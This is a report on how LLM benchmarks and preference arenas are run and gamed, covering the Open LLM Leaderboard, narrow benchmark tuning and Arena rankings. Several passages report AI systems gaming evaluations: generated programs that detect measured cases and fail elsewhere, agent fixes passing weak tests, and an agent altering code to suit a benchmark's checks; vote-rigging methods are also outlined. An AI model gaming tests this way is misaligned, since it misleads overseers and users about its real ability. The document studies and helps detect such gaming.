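In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks. The best models had reached human level on several of them, and GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions had got into fine-tuning datasets. Some tests also had faults. On GSM8K, for example, the harness cut off answers at the first colon, which penalised models that explained their work at length.

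| New benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder knowledge questions with ten options each |
| GPQA | Answer science questions written by specialists |
| MuSR | Solve murder mysteries and other puzzles of about 1,000 words |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from a set of school competitions |
| IFEval | Obey exact instructions, such as using no capital letters |
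| BIG-Bench Hard | Handle 23 kinds of task, from logic to sarcasm |

Hugging Face also rescaled the scores so that guessing earned nothing. If *g* is the percentage that a model would get by guessing, then

rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − *g*) / (100 − *g*)

Any score below the guessing level counts as zero. Hugging Face gives an example with two tests, one that requires written answers and one with two options per question. Model A scores 0 and 52, and model B scores 10 and 40, so A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. Guessing on the two-option test would score about 50, so A's 52 becomes 4 on the new scale and B's 40 becomes 0. B then has the higher average, 5 to 2.

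Rescaling also changes how much each test counts. One more point on a test with two options becomes two points on the new scale, but only 1.1 on a test with ten options.

The new averages were much lower. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with 43.02 out of 100, followed by Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct with 36.67. These figures don't show how inflated version 1's averages were, because the tests were harder and the scale was new. The rescaling did make some weaknesses easier to see. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored only 4.92 on GPQA, equivalent to answering about 29% of questions correctly when guessing would get 25%. The base model it came from scored 19.67.

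Some models rose or fell by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. This was probably partly because some models lost an advantage they had gained from leaked questions. But a model could also fall because it was bad at competition mathematics, and when scores are close, a small change in score can mean a large change in rank. Five of the old top ten, all large models from companies, kept fairly stable positions.

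Hugging Face also changed the order in which it tested models. It had previously tested them in order of arrival, but now users with an account could vote for models, and those with the most votes went first. This kept large numbers of variants from delaying models that people were waiting for, but it did not affect scores. The maintainers also drew up a list of trusted developers, including Meta, Google, Mistral and some hobbyists, and visitors could choose to see only their models. A developer whose model did not make the list suspected favouritism.

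Version 2 still used public questions. GPQA asked users not to post its questions in plain text and put the download behind an access form, which made accidental leaks less likely. Developers could still train on the other five tests. Hugging Face had chosen benchmarks that seemed uncontaminated at the time, but that advantage was bound to fade.

The site also still relied on developers to label their merges. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit found models in the top 50 that were described as merges but listed as non-merged. fblgit was a competing developer and had something to gain by pointing this out. The maintainers agreed to flag such cases, so readers of the archived ranking should check a model's description and not rely on the merge filter alone.

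Another scoring fault came to light in February 2025. The program that marked the MATH problems had rejected correct answers because of their format. Hugging Face rescored 3,751 entries, and the average MATH score rose by 4.66 points. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. That is over three times the largest move reported when version 2 began, though the correction affected only one of the six tests.

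### The case for the leaderboard

The research firm SemiAnalysis had criticized the leaderboard in 2023, before the wave of merges. It accused Hugging Face of tricking open developers into making models that were "useless for real usage". SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel added that people trained models on the answers to TruthfulQA and then announced that they had matched GPT-4.

Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* replied that few people took the ranking so literally. Its author had worked on the leaderboard and admitted to some bias. Companies and researchers used the leaderboard to find models worth trying, and it helped unknown developers get noticed. Those who planned to do their own fine-tuning mostly looked at base models and could ignore the many fine-tuned models competing for rank. The author blamed launch announcements for much of the exaggeration. The developers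 of Falcon 180B, for example, knew their model had a mixed record, but their employer's announcement stressed its top ranking.

The ranking of base models seems to have been more reliable. It barely changed when Hugging Face added three benchmarks in autumn 2023, whereas many of the larger fine-tuned models changed rank. A high rank on version 1 was therefore decent evidence for a claim about a base model, but very weak evidence for a claim about a merge of 7-billion-parameter models in early 2024.

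The leaderboard was also far more open than most sources of scores. Hugging Face ran every model with the same harness and published each model's individual answers, so outsiders could check a developer's marketing figures against an independent run and investigate the ranking itself. Users looked for outliers by comparing MMLU scores among models of the same size, and they found the contamination cases by following public records from one model to the next. When a company tests 27 private versions of a model on a preference arena, outsiders have no such records to follow.

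Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that results became public and permanent once a developer submitted a model, which discouraged selective reporting, though developers could ask Hugging Face to remove an old entry when they submitted an improved version. Developers could also enter many variants and advertise the best, but the variants were visible, so an outsider could count them and allow for luck in the best score.

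### Closure and what replaced it

Hugging Face stopped accepting models for the leaderboard on 13 March 2025, when version 2 listed 4,576. According to Kearns, the maintainers' reason was that models had improved at reasoning and agent tasks, which the six benchmarks did not measure. They did not blame contamination, though Fourrier raised it in a talk that spring. Fourrier wrote in the slides, *Panorama of LM evaluations* (2025), that rankings hold only "as long as everyone plays fair".

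The day after the closure, burtenshaw called the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" and recommended community-maintained alternatives, including Chatbot Arena and a ranking for agents. One user objected that small developers had lost the only place where they could compare their models with everyone else's. The complaint was fair because most of the alternatives covered fewer models or a single kind of task.

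Hugging Face now lets others report benchmark results, under a system introduced in its *Community Evals* (2026). A participating benchmark's page displays its own leaderboard and a file that specifies how to run the test. Developers store their models' scores alongside the weights, and any user can submit a score for any model, with a link to the score's source. A badge marks results that someone can reproduce. MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam were among the first benchmarks to take part.

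Hugging Face concedes that this will not stop anyone from training on test questions. It also no longer runs every model itself, which was the old leaderboard's main strength. Scores on the same page can come from a developer, a paper or an outside tester. Developers can also hide results that other people submit for their models, so a missing score may mean that a developer hid an unfavorable result. Before comparing two models, a reader should check who ran each test, whether it has the badge, and whether the developer has closed any less favorable submissions.

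## Checking for training aimed at the benchmark

A benchmark score can exaggerate what a model can do even if the developer kept every test question out of the training data. Training on similar tasks may mostly teach the model to do well on that kind of test. This is called narrow tuning, or "benchmaxxing" in slang. It is harder to prove than leaked test questions because there is no copied text to find, and because some of the practices behind it are ordinary parts of building a model.

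### How a score can outrun ability

The mildest form of training aimed at a benchmark is practice with its format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes how developers began mixing test-like material into base models' training data in late 2023. For example, the developers of Qwen added instructions with answers, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. A model without this practice may do no better than guessing, even if it is as knowledgeable as one that has learned to pick a letter.

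For agents, this training is usually reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 such tasks for training models to work at a command line. The researchers checked them for overlap with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. This kind of check can find copied or reworded questions, but it isn't designed to reject new tasks that exercise the same skills in the same setting. Vendors also build such tasks. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers 50 tasks that share the premise of a public benchmark from Meta, in which a model must rebuild a program that it can run but not read. It recommends this type of task for reinforcement learning.

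Selection by benchmark score can have a similar effect. A training run produces many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and developers use benchmark numbers to decide "which checkpoint ships", according to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. They choose their data and training settings the same way.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) illustrates the effect of selecting on test results. Three closed models wrote programs for graphics chips, and a loop kept each new version that beat the old one on the measured cases. Nobody told the models to game the test, but 16 of the 53 improvements failed to carry over to cases outside the measured set. Some of the winning programs checked whether they were running a measured case and were slow or wrong on the others. The 30% failure rate is for selected programs, so it is not an estimate for selected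 model checkpoints.

A developer can also make its model look better by choosing which scores to publish, even if every published score is correct. Suppose two models have the same average score over 40 benchmarks, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5 points across the benchmarks. If one developer publishes only the 20 results most favourable to its model, that model will appear to lead by about 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, where 0.8 is the average of the upper half of a standard bell curve.

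### Giving every model the same practice

Outsiders rarely know how much practice a model has had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got around this by giving every model so much of the same practice that earlier differences should no longer matter. They worked as follows:

1. They took 56 open base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and estimated the computation behind each one as 6 × parameters × training tokens.
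2. They tested the models on MMLU and GSM8K and compared those from before November 2023 with later ones.
3. They fine-tuned every model on the same data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.
4. They tested the models again.

Newer models often had more computation behind them, so the researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

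accuracy = *r* + *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computation used in training, and *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

| Test | Newer models' lead before the shared practice | Difference after it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
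| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models' lead almost disappeared, mainly because the older models improved so much. Some older models that had scored no better than guessing gained ten points or more.

The last two rows help to rule out leaked questions as the explanation. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and the newer models had no clear lead by that method. They led only when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice. A model that had memorized the answers should have done well with both methods. When the researchers scored MMLU by the continuation method, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8, so they were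 better at multiple-choice tests but did not seem to have more knowledge.

The researchers also produced the effect on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups received more of the same training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Models still improved overall, because developers kept using more computation, which this comparison holds equal. Llama 3 8B also matched Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of training computation, and the smaller model is far cheaper to run. But progress per unit of computation was about a sixth of what it had appeared to be from the raw scores.

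All 56 models were open, so the study didn't directly measure the gap between open and closed models. Repeating the study for Kimi K3 would require fine-tuning a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and the developers of its closed rivals would have to allow the same training on their models.

### Changing the test slightly

A much easier check is to alter the benchmark and see how far the scores fall. *Brittlebench* (2026) made small changes to prompts and measured how well the new ranking of models agreed with the old one, where a correlation of 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.82 with typing errors and 0.63 with changes to line breaks. When the prompt included solved examples, these rose to 0.95 and 0.74. A narrow lead is weak evidence if it depends on where the line breaks fall.

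Speech recognition provides a more direct sign of tuning to a benchmark. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that many of the highest-scoring models on two public benchmarks tended to write the benchmark's transcript even when the audio contradicted it. They seemed to pick up acoustic cues typical of the benchmark's recordings.

For programming, the most relevant experiment uses DeepSWE, whose makers wrote its tasks from scratch to limit leaks, as Epoch AI explains. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by demanding lowercase file names, and called the result MaxxBench. They updated the tests to match. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues ran two open models on both versions:

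| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

Drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between them easily could be. K3.1 Pro also kept most of its lead over DeepSeek. The main weakness is that Qin and colleagues did not rerun any closed model. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, which would lower every model's score. Only a larger drop for the open models than for closed ones would suggest that tuning had made the open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

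Other experiments show that closed models lose points too. *SWE-Touch* (2026) edited about a dozen lines of the code while an agent was working on it. Across nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, scores fell by an average of 4.9 points on 25 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 points on 25 tasks from DeepSWE. Removing the edit history from SWE-Bench Pro also lowered the scores of both closed and open models. GPT-6 Astra needed a special scaffold to get its near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3.

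Changing how answers are graded can affect scores as much as changing the tasks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The five best agents lost 14.6 points on average, and every agent in the top 30 changed rank. Many of the agents' fixes had passed the original tests without being correct. Training that rewards whatever passes the tests could cause such a drop, but so could ordinary mistakes that the old tests missed.

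### The dispute over Kimi K3

Jack Clark and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspected tuning in Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights. Clark thought the brittleness he saw in K3 might come from tuning that had harmed its ability to generalise, but he gave no example. In the same newsletter, he noted that earlier open models had trailed further on long hacking exercises than on short ones. He took this as a sign that open models can be strong on the surface but generalise less well.

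Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* reported that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol used in similar tests. K3's results were also uneven. It came first by a wide margin on the strictest measure of a legal benchmark, but it ranked a tier below Sol on one outsider's private security test, and another tester found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most of a set of security benchmarks. Moonshot's launch table had no hacking tests. Mowshowitz concluded that the benchmarks "modestly overstate" K3's relative ability. He also quoted Gavin Leech's guess that tuning accounted for a quarter of K3's unusually large benchmark gains.

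These observations have other explanations. Maximum effort is a setting that any tester can change, and using it makes a test more expensive but does not make the score false. K3 may be weak at hacking because Moonshot left hacking out of its training data, or because Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Claude, which refuses many hacking requests. In either case, the weakness would not show that Moonshot had tuned K3 to other benchmarks.

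Mowshowitz also collected results that suggest broad ability. K3 came second on a benchmark of debates between models and third on both a word-grouping puzzle and a test of visual reasoning. It did well on office work, and it beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on a computational biology benchmark, where no earlier open model had come close to doing so. Tuning for a handful of programming tests would be unlikely to produce all of these results. K3 was also the largest open model so far, so a general improvement was to be expected.

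In July, the claim of benchmark tuning rested mostly on suspicion. What both sides observed is consistent with a modest amount of tuning on top of a real and broad gain.

The evidence against K3.1 Pro is much stronger. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's extra reinforcement learning covered hundreds of kinds of task. That could have improved it generally, but its score rose about ten times as much on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as on Humanity's Last Exam. The model also repeated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests, which points to a leak as well as tuning. The drop on MaxxBench adds to the suspicion, but Qin and colleagues did not test K3 on the altered tasks, so their results can't show whether the extra training caused the drop.

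### If every developer tunes

One defence of models tuned for a benchmark is that every developer does this, so the comparison stays fair. Closed developers do have the same incentive, because according to OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified scores had become standard in frontier model announcements.

The defence works only if tuning has raised both scores equally:

apparent gap = real gap + closed model's gain from tuning − open model's gain from tuning

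If the closed model is really 10 points better but tuning has added 5 points to its score and 15 to the open model's, the two will tie. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found large differences in how much tuning had raised different models' scores. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked far better than the Llama 2 and Pythia families, but after all three were given the same practice, they followed nearly the same trend.

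Closed models may differ from each other in the same way. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a harder version of the company's programming benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. Tuning to the old version could explain why Gemini lost more than twice as many points, but the harder tasks may also have exposed an existing difference in ability.

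The comparison becomes fair once both models have been trained so much on tasks like the benchmark's that more such training would hardly help. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal for everyone. A tester can check how much training an open model has had on benchmark-like tasks by fine-tuning it on more of them. If its score barely changes, it had probably had plenty already.

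### If the practice is useful

The other defence is that a model trained on thousands of programming tasks has learned to program, which is often true. K3.1 Pro still solved 68% of the altered tasks, and a company whose work resembles those tasks has little reason to care how the model learned to do them.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make software run faster, deals with the same problem. It accepts that specialising in one fixed job can be sound engineering, and proposes replacing the test's contents with equivalent ones. A real improvement should keep most of its benefit after the replacement. One agent's improvement would not have kept it, because the agent had worked out how the benchmark checked the program and changed the code to suit those checks.

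By this standard, skill at picking lettered options has little use outside exams, and a remembered rule from a hidden test is useless once the rule changes. Practice at repairing software is very useful, but it can only support a claim that an open model matches the frontier at repairing software. A claim of general parity needs similar results on work the developer did not train for.

### Signs of narrow tuning

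The first two signs below deserve the most weight because they are the hardest for a developer to prepare for. A tester should also look for all the signs in the closed rival.

| What to check | Suggests narrow tuning | Suggests a general gain |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the tasks | The model loses clearly more points than its rivals | It loses about as many as they do |
| Other tests of the same skill | The gain is large on one well-known benchmark and small elsewhere | Lesser-known tests show a similar gain |
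| Equal practice for both models | The rival catches up | The lead remains |
| A different prompt format or scaffold | The lead exists only in the developer's own set-up | The lead holds in several set-ups |
| The model's output | It follows rules that the task does not contain | It follows new instructions that contradict the familiar version |
| The developer's list of benchmarks | Standard tests are missing, and outsiders find the model weak on them | The list includes tests that the model loses |

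## Reading votes from human-preference arenas

A preference arena has no answer key that could leak into training data, and its visitors make new requests every day. But a developer can still tune a model to win votes, and people may vote for a wrong answer.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the best-known arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts the annualized revenue of its paid evaluation service at $100 million. Every major AI laboratory uses the site, so Arena has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

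### From votes to ratings

Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between pairs. If models A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of the votes between the two, because 1/(1 + 10^(−20/400)) is about 0.53.

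| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every rating would change none of these percentages. A rating of 1683 for building web pages therefore can't be compared with one of 1483 for text.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site finds the ratings. It gives each model a strength *β* and assumes that the left-hand model wins with probability

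*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*β*_left − *β*_right)))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, using all the votes at once. Multiplying each strength by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding a constant converts it to the Elo scale.

This method can rate two models that have rarely been compared directly, because it also uses their results against other models. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, the formula predicts that A beats C in 76%. Real voters may not be so consistent. For example, they might like C's style more when they see it next to A's.

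Each rating also has a margin of error. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking in late November with 1527 ± 10 from 4,255 votes. Gemini 4 Argon had 1520 ± 5 from 28,856 votes. The margin for the difference is about √(10² + 5²), or 11 points, so a 7-point lead is too small to show which model is better. When two models are 20 points apart, about 1,150 direct votes between them are needed to be reasonably sure the gap isn't chance.

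### What voters can judge

The person who votes also wrote the request, so they are better placed than anyone using an answer key to judge whether the tone is right, the layout is easy to read and the reply deals with what was asked. These qualities account for much of what makes everyday help good, but most benchmarks ignore them.

Voters are much worse at judging whether a difficult answer is correct. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* found that raters were impressed by confident answers from models that knew no more than they had before imitation training. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Having judges rate accuracy separately from other qualities helped when the judge was a language model but made no significant difference to crowdsourced ratings.

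Surge AI goes further, arguing that the arena's users don't check facts and that nobody removes the careless ones. Surge AI sells data from human raters, so it has an interest in making unpaid volunteers look unreliable. Its criticism is still plausible for requests where checking an answer takes much longer than reading it.

The rankings suggest that text votes don't reflect many of the differences between models. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat K3 by a wide margin on Terminal-Bench 4.0, perhaps partly because it had memorized test rules, and by a few points on Humanity's Last Exam. But voters apparently see no difference between the two in the text arena, where K3.1 Pro scores 1483 ± 8 and K3 scores 1488 ± 4.

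Something similar happens with closed models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 1502 in the text arena, level with the company's much older Opus 4.6 at 1503. No OpenAI model is in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra is 30 points ahead of K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench Science. Most chat requests are probably too easy to separate such models. The text arena has no maximum score, but it has a weakness similar to that of a saturated benchmark.

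### How style control moves the rankings

Since voters respond to length and formatting, a developer can gain points by making a model write longer answers with more headings. In August 2024 the arena's researchers introduced a correction called style control. It adds four style measurements to the Bradley-Terry formula: the length of the answer and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each one, the formula uses the difference between the two answers divided by their total. For length, this is

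*z* = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give an absolute *z* of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would notice the difference only in the second pair. The computer then estimates the effect of each style feature along with the strengths of the models.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are always twice as long. Suppose also that when two models are equally good, voters choose the answer that is twice as long 55% of the time. Length would then account for 35 points of A's lead, and style control would cut the lead to about 35.

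Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, the small closed models GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini dropped below most of the frontier models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and Llama climbed to third place on a set of harder requests. Llama had therefore been losing votes to closed models partly because of differences in writing style.

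Style control also changes Kimi K3's rank. In Arena's September 2026 ranking without style control, K3 was 23rd, 36 points behind the leader. In the default ranking of 7 September, which applies style control, K3 was 12th, 18 points behind, by IT之家's count. The two lists are from slightly different dates, but K3's default rating barely moved all autumn, so style control probably explains most of the difference. K3's rank does not seem to come from long or heavily formatted answers.

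Style control can also overcorrect. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and may make it better, and the formula then attributes some of the model's real quality to length. It also can't correct for features it doesn't measure. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emoji and tone, but warned that a positive tone might go together with better answers. Scale AI's rival arena, described in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also adjusts for how long each answer takes to load, which is useful when an open model runs on a slow host.

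### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on the arena. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an open model appeared to have nearly reached the frontier. Its predecessor, Llama 3.1 405B, was then rated 1268, which meant voters should have preferred the new model about 70% of the time.

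The arena ranked a different version of the model from the one people could download. Meta had tuned the experimental arena version for conversation, and it wrote long, cheerful replies full of emoji. With style control, which did not yet adjust for emoji or tone, it fell only from second to fifth.

Within days, the arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that anyone could read the answers, changed their policy, and added the released version to the ranking, where it entered at about 32nd place. By November 2026 it was 260th, a few places below Llama 3.1 405B.

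People really did prefer the experimental version's answers, so its rating didn't require rigged votes or leaked questions. The announcement was misleading because it used one model's rating to promote another. A reader could have caught this by comparing the model's name on the arena with the name of the download. *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”* (Willison, 2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later complaining that the arena was skewed toward particular uses that ordinary people often don't have. That criticism is fair, but Meta had chosen to advertise the result.

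### Private tests and unequal data

Maverick's experimental version was one of many tested on the arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues examined 2 million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the data came from the arena's public releases. The researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025, along with the models' answers to questions about their identity, to find models that companies were testing under false names. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in one month before the launch of Llama 4.

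Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own open models in LMArena and thought it was getting too few votes. LMArena, which had its own reputation to defend, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They disagree on four points.

The study argued that a developer could privately test many versions, publish only the best score and raise its score by more than 100 points. LMArena replied that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimated that the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

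The arena's number is about what luck would produce. When Kimi K3 had 3,024 votes, its margin of error was 11 points, which implies a standard error of about 5.6. The highest score among 50 equally good entries will on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or 13 points, by the best-of-many calculation used earlier for benchmark scores.

But the versions may not be equally good at winning votes. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above the average version. A gain of 100 points would require a standard deviation of about 50. This kind of gain does not disappear with new votes. LMArena considers it a benefit because the site has helped a developer find the version that people like most. Users do benefit, as long as the developer releases that version.

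The two sides also disagreed about fairness. The arena said its March 2024 policy let any developer test as many variants as the system had room for, and noted that Cohere had tested nine private models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues explain that Cohere had done no private testing before their study and submitted variants as part of it. The arena promised to state the rule more clearly and to mark some scores as provisional. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would stay provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

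The study estimated that closed models received 61.4% of the arena's data, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. Together, 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and another 41 models whose developers had also published their training data and code received 8.9%. The arena objected that open models' true share was 40.9% and that the study had left out models such as Llama and Gemma.

The study and the arena disagree less than it seems. The study's two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to the arena's number. The arena was objecting to a figure of about 9%, which covers only the smaller group. Either way, two closed developers together received more data than all 83 open-weight models.

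The arena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. According to Singh and colleagues, models from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI. When a model appears less often, its score has a wider margin of error and its developer learns less about what voters want.

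**Training on arena data.** The researchers trained models on mixtures with different shares of arena data to see how much it helped. A model trained without any won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test made from arena requests, while one trained on a mixture with 70% arena data won 49.9%. LMArena replied that this does not show what would happen on the arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as the judge.

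The objection is correct, and the 112% does not measure a gain in arena rating. But the experiment still shows that training on arena requests can greatly improve results on a similar test. This is the same problem as tuning a model narrowly to a benchmark, except that the largest companies get the most arena data to train on.

**Removed models.** The arena stops showing old models to voters. Its official list had 47 removals, but the researchers found that it had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without notice, and 64% of those were open. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly. A retired model keeps its rating, which depends on the requests and rivals it faced. If visitors have since begun to ask harder questions, that rating can make the retired model look too strong or too weak beside a new one.

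Open models can therefore gain or lose from the arena's faults. Private testing made Meta's open model look much better than it was. Most other open developers were at a disadvantage because they got fewer votes and less training data, and their models were removed earlier. Before style control, voters' preference for long answers also put them at a disadvantage.

### Rigged votes and dropped votes

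An arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but an attacker can often work them out. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues identified the model behind a reply with more than 95% accuracy. An attacker who always voted for the same model could then change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes. They tested the attack on an offline copy of the arena and worked with its developers on defences such as better detection of automated voters.

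Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a small number of extra wins can raise a model's rating enough to change its rank. If a model has won half of 3,000 votes, another 100 wins would bring its share to 51.6% and add about 11 points to its rating. K3.1 Pro has more votes, so it would need about 250 more wins for the same gain. That would move it from 27th place to around 14th, because the ratings in that part of the list are close together.

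Any one model appears in only about 1% of contests, so an attacker would have to go through some 25,000 of them to cast those 250 votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. Since the site calculates all ratings together, a vote between two other models can also help the target, for example by lowering a rival just above it. In simulations with about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred new votes of this kind could raise a model's rank. These studies show that rigging is possible, but they don't show that anyone has done it for a particular model.

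Rankings can also change without any dishonest votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. In one set of about 57,000 arena votes, removing two was enough. On MT-Bench, a smaller comparison with expert judges and carefully written questions, it took removing 83 of 2,575.

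The arena result is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately picked the two most influential votes and the top two models were already almost tied. No two votes could reverse a lead of 100 points. The result is a good reason to ignore which model ranks first when the second is within the margin of error.

### Where open models rank now

In the week to 29 November 2026, all of the top 15 models for text came from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and all were closed. The highest Chinese model was the open Kimi K3, in 22nd place. IT之家 gives these results for K3.1 Pro:

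| Ranking | Leader | K3.1 Pro | Votes the leader should win against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | 27th, 1483 | 56% |
| Front-end coding | Claude Fable 5.2, 1822 | 17th, 1683 | 69% |
| Agents | Claude Fable 5.2, 27.4% | 24th, 3.9% | Not applicable |

The agent ranking uses a percentage called net improvement, which draws on signals such as whether users confirm that a task succeeded. It can't be converted into a share of votes, but the gap is large compared with the leader's margin of three points. K3.1 Pro falls further behind as the work becomes more like a real project.

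Other open models score a little lower in text. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked 30th the week before with a score of 1482, according to IT之家, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1458. Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 60% of votes against DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Arena's September list without style control, open models held 8 of the top 50 places and 24 of the next 50.

Alibaba's Qwen4 Max ranks ninth in front-end coding, the highest of any Chinese model. But it is probably closed, since Arena's September list labeled Alibaba's leading models proprietary.

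A rank can also fall while the rating stays the same, as K3's results in the text arena show:

| Date (2026) | K3's rank | K3's rating | Leader's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 9th | 1486 | 1507 |
| 7 September | 12th | 1489 | 1507 |
| 30 November | 22nd | 1488 | 1527 |

K3 fell from ninth place in July to 22nd in November because developers released models that people liked better. Voters liked K3 as much as before relative to the same rivals. The top-ranked model could expect 53% of votes against K3 in July and 56% in November, a much smaller change than the drop in rank suggests.

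### Kimi K3's lead in front-end coding

The best arena result for an open model came in July 2026, when K3 took first place in front-end coding, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Notebookcheck reported that K3's predecessor had ranked 18th on the same list. The first-place result was the main evidence behind Axios' headline that China had erased America's lead.

*WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, describes a contest in which visitors ask for a website or small application and choose between two models' versions. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a model does better if it can make applications that are appealing and work as the user intended. Voters can judge much of this by looking at the page and clicking on it, but they are less likely to notice whether the code is secure or easy to maintain.

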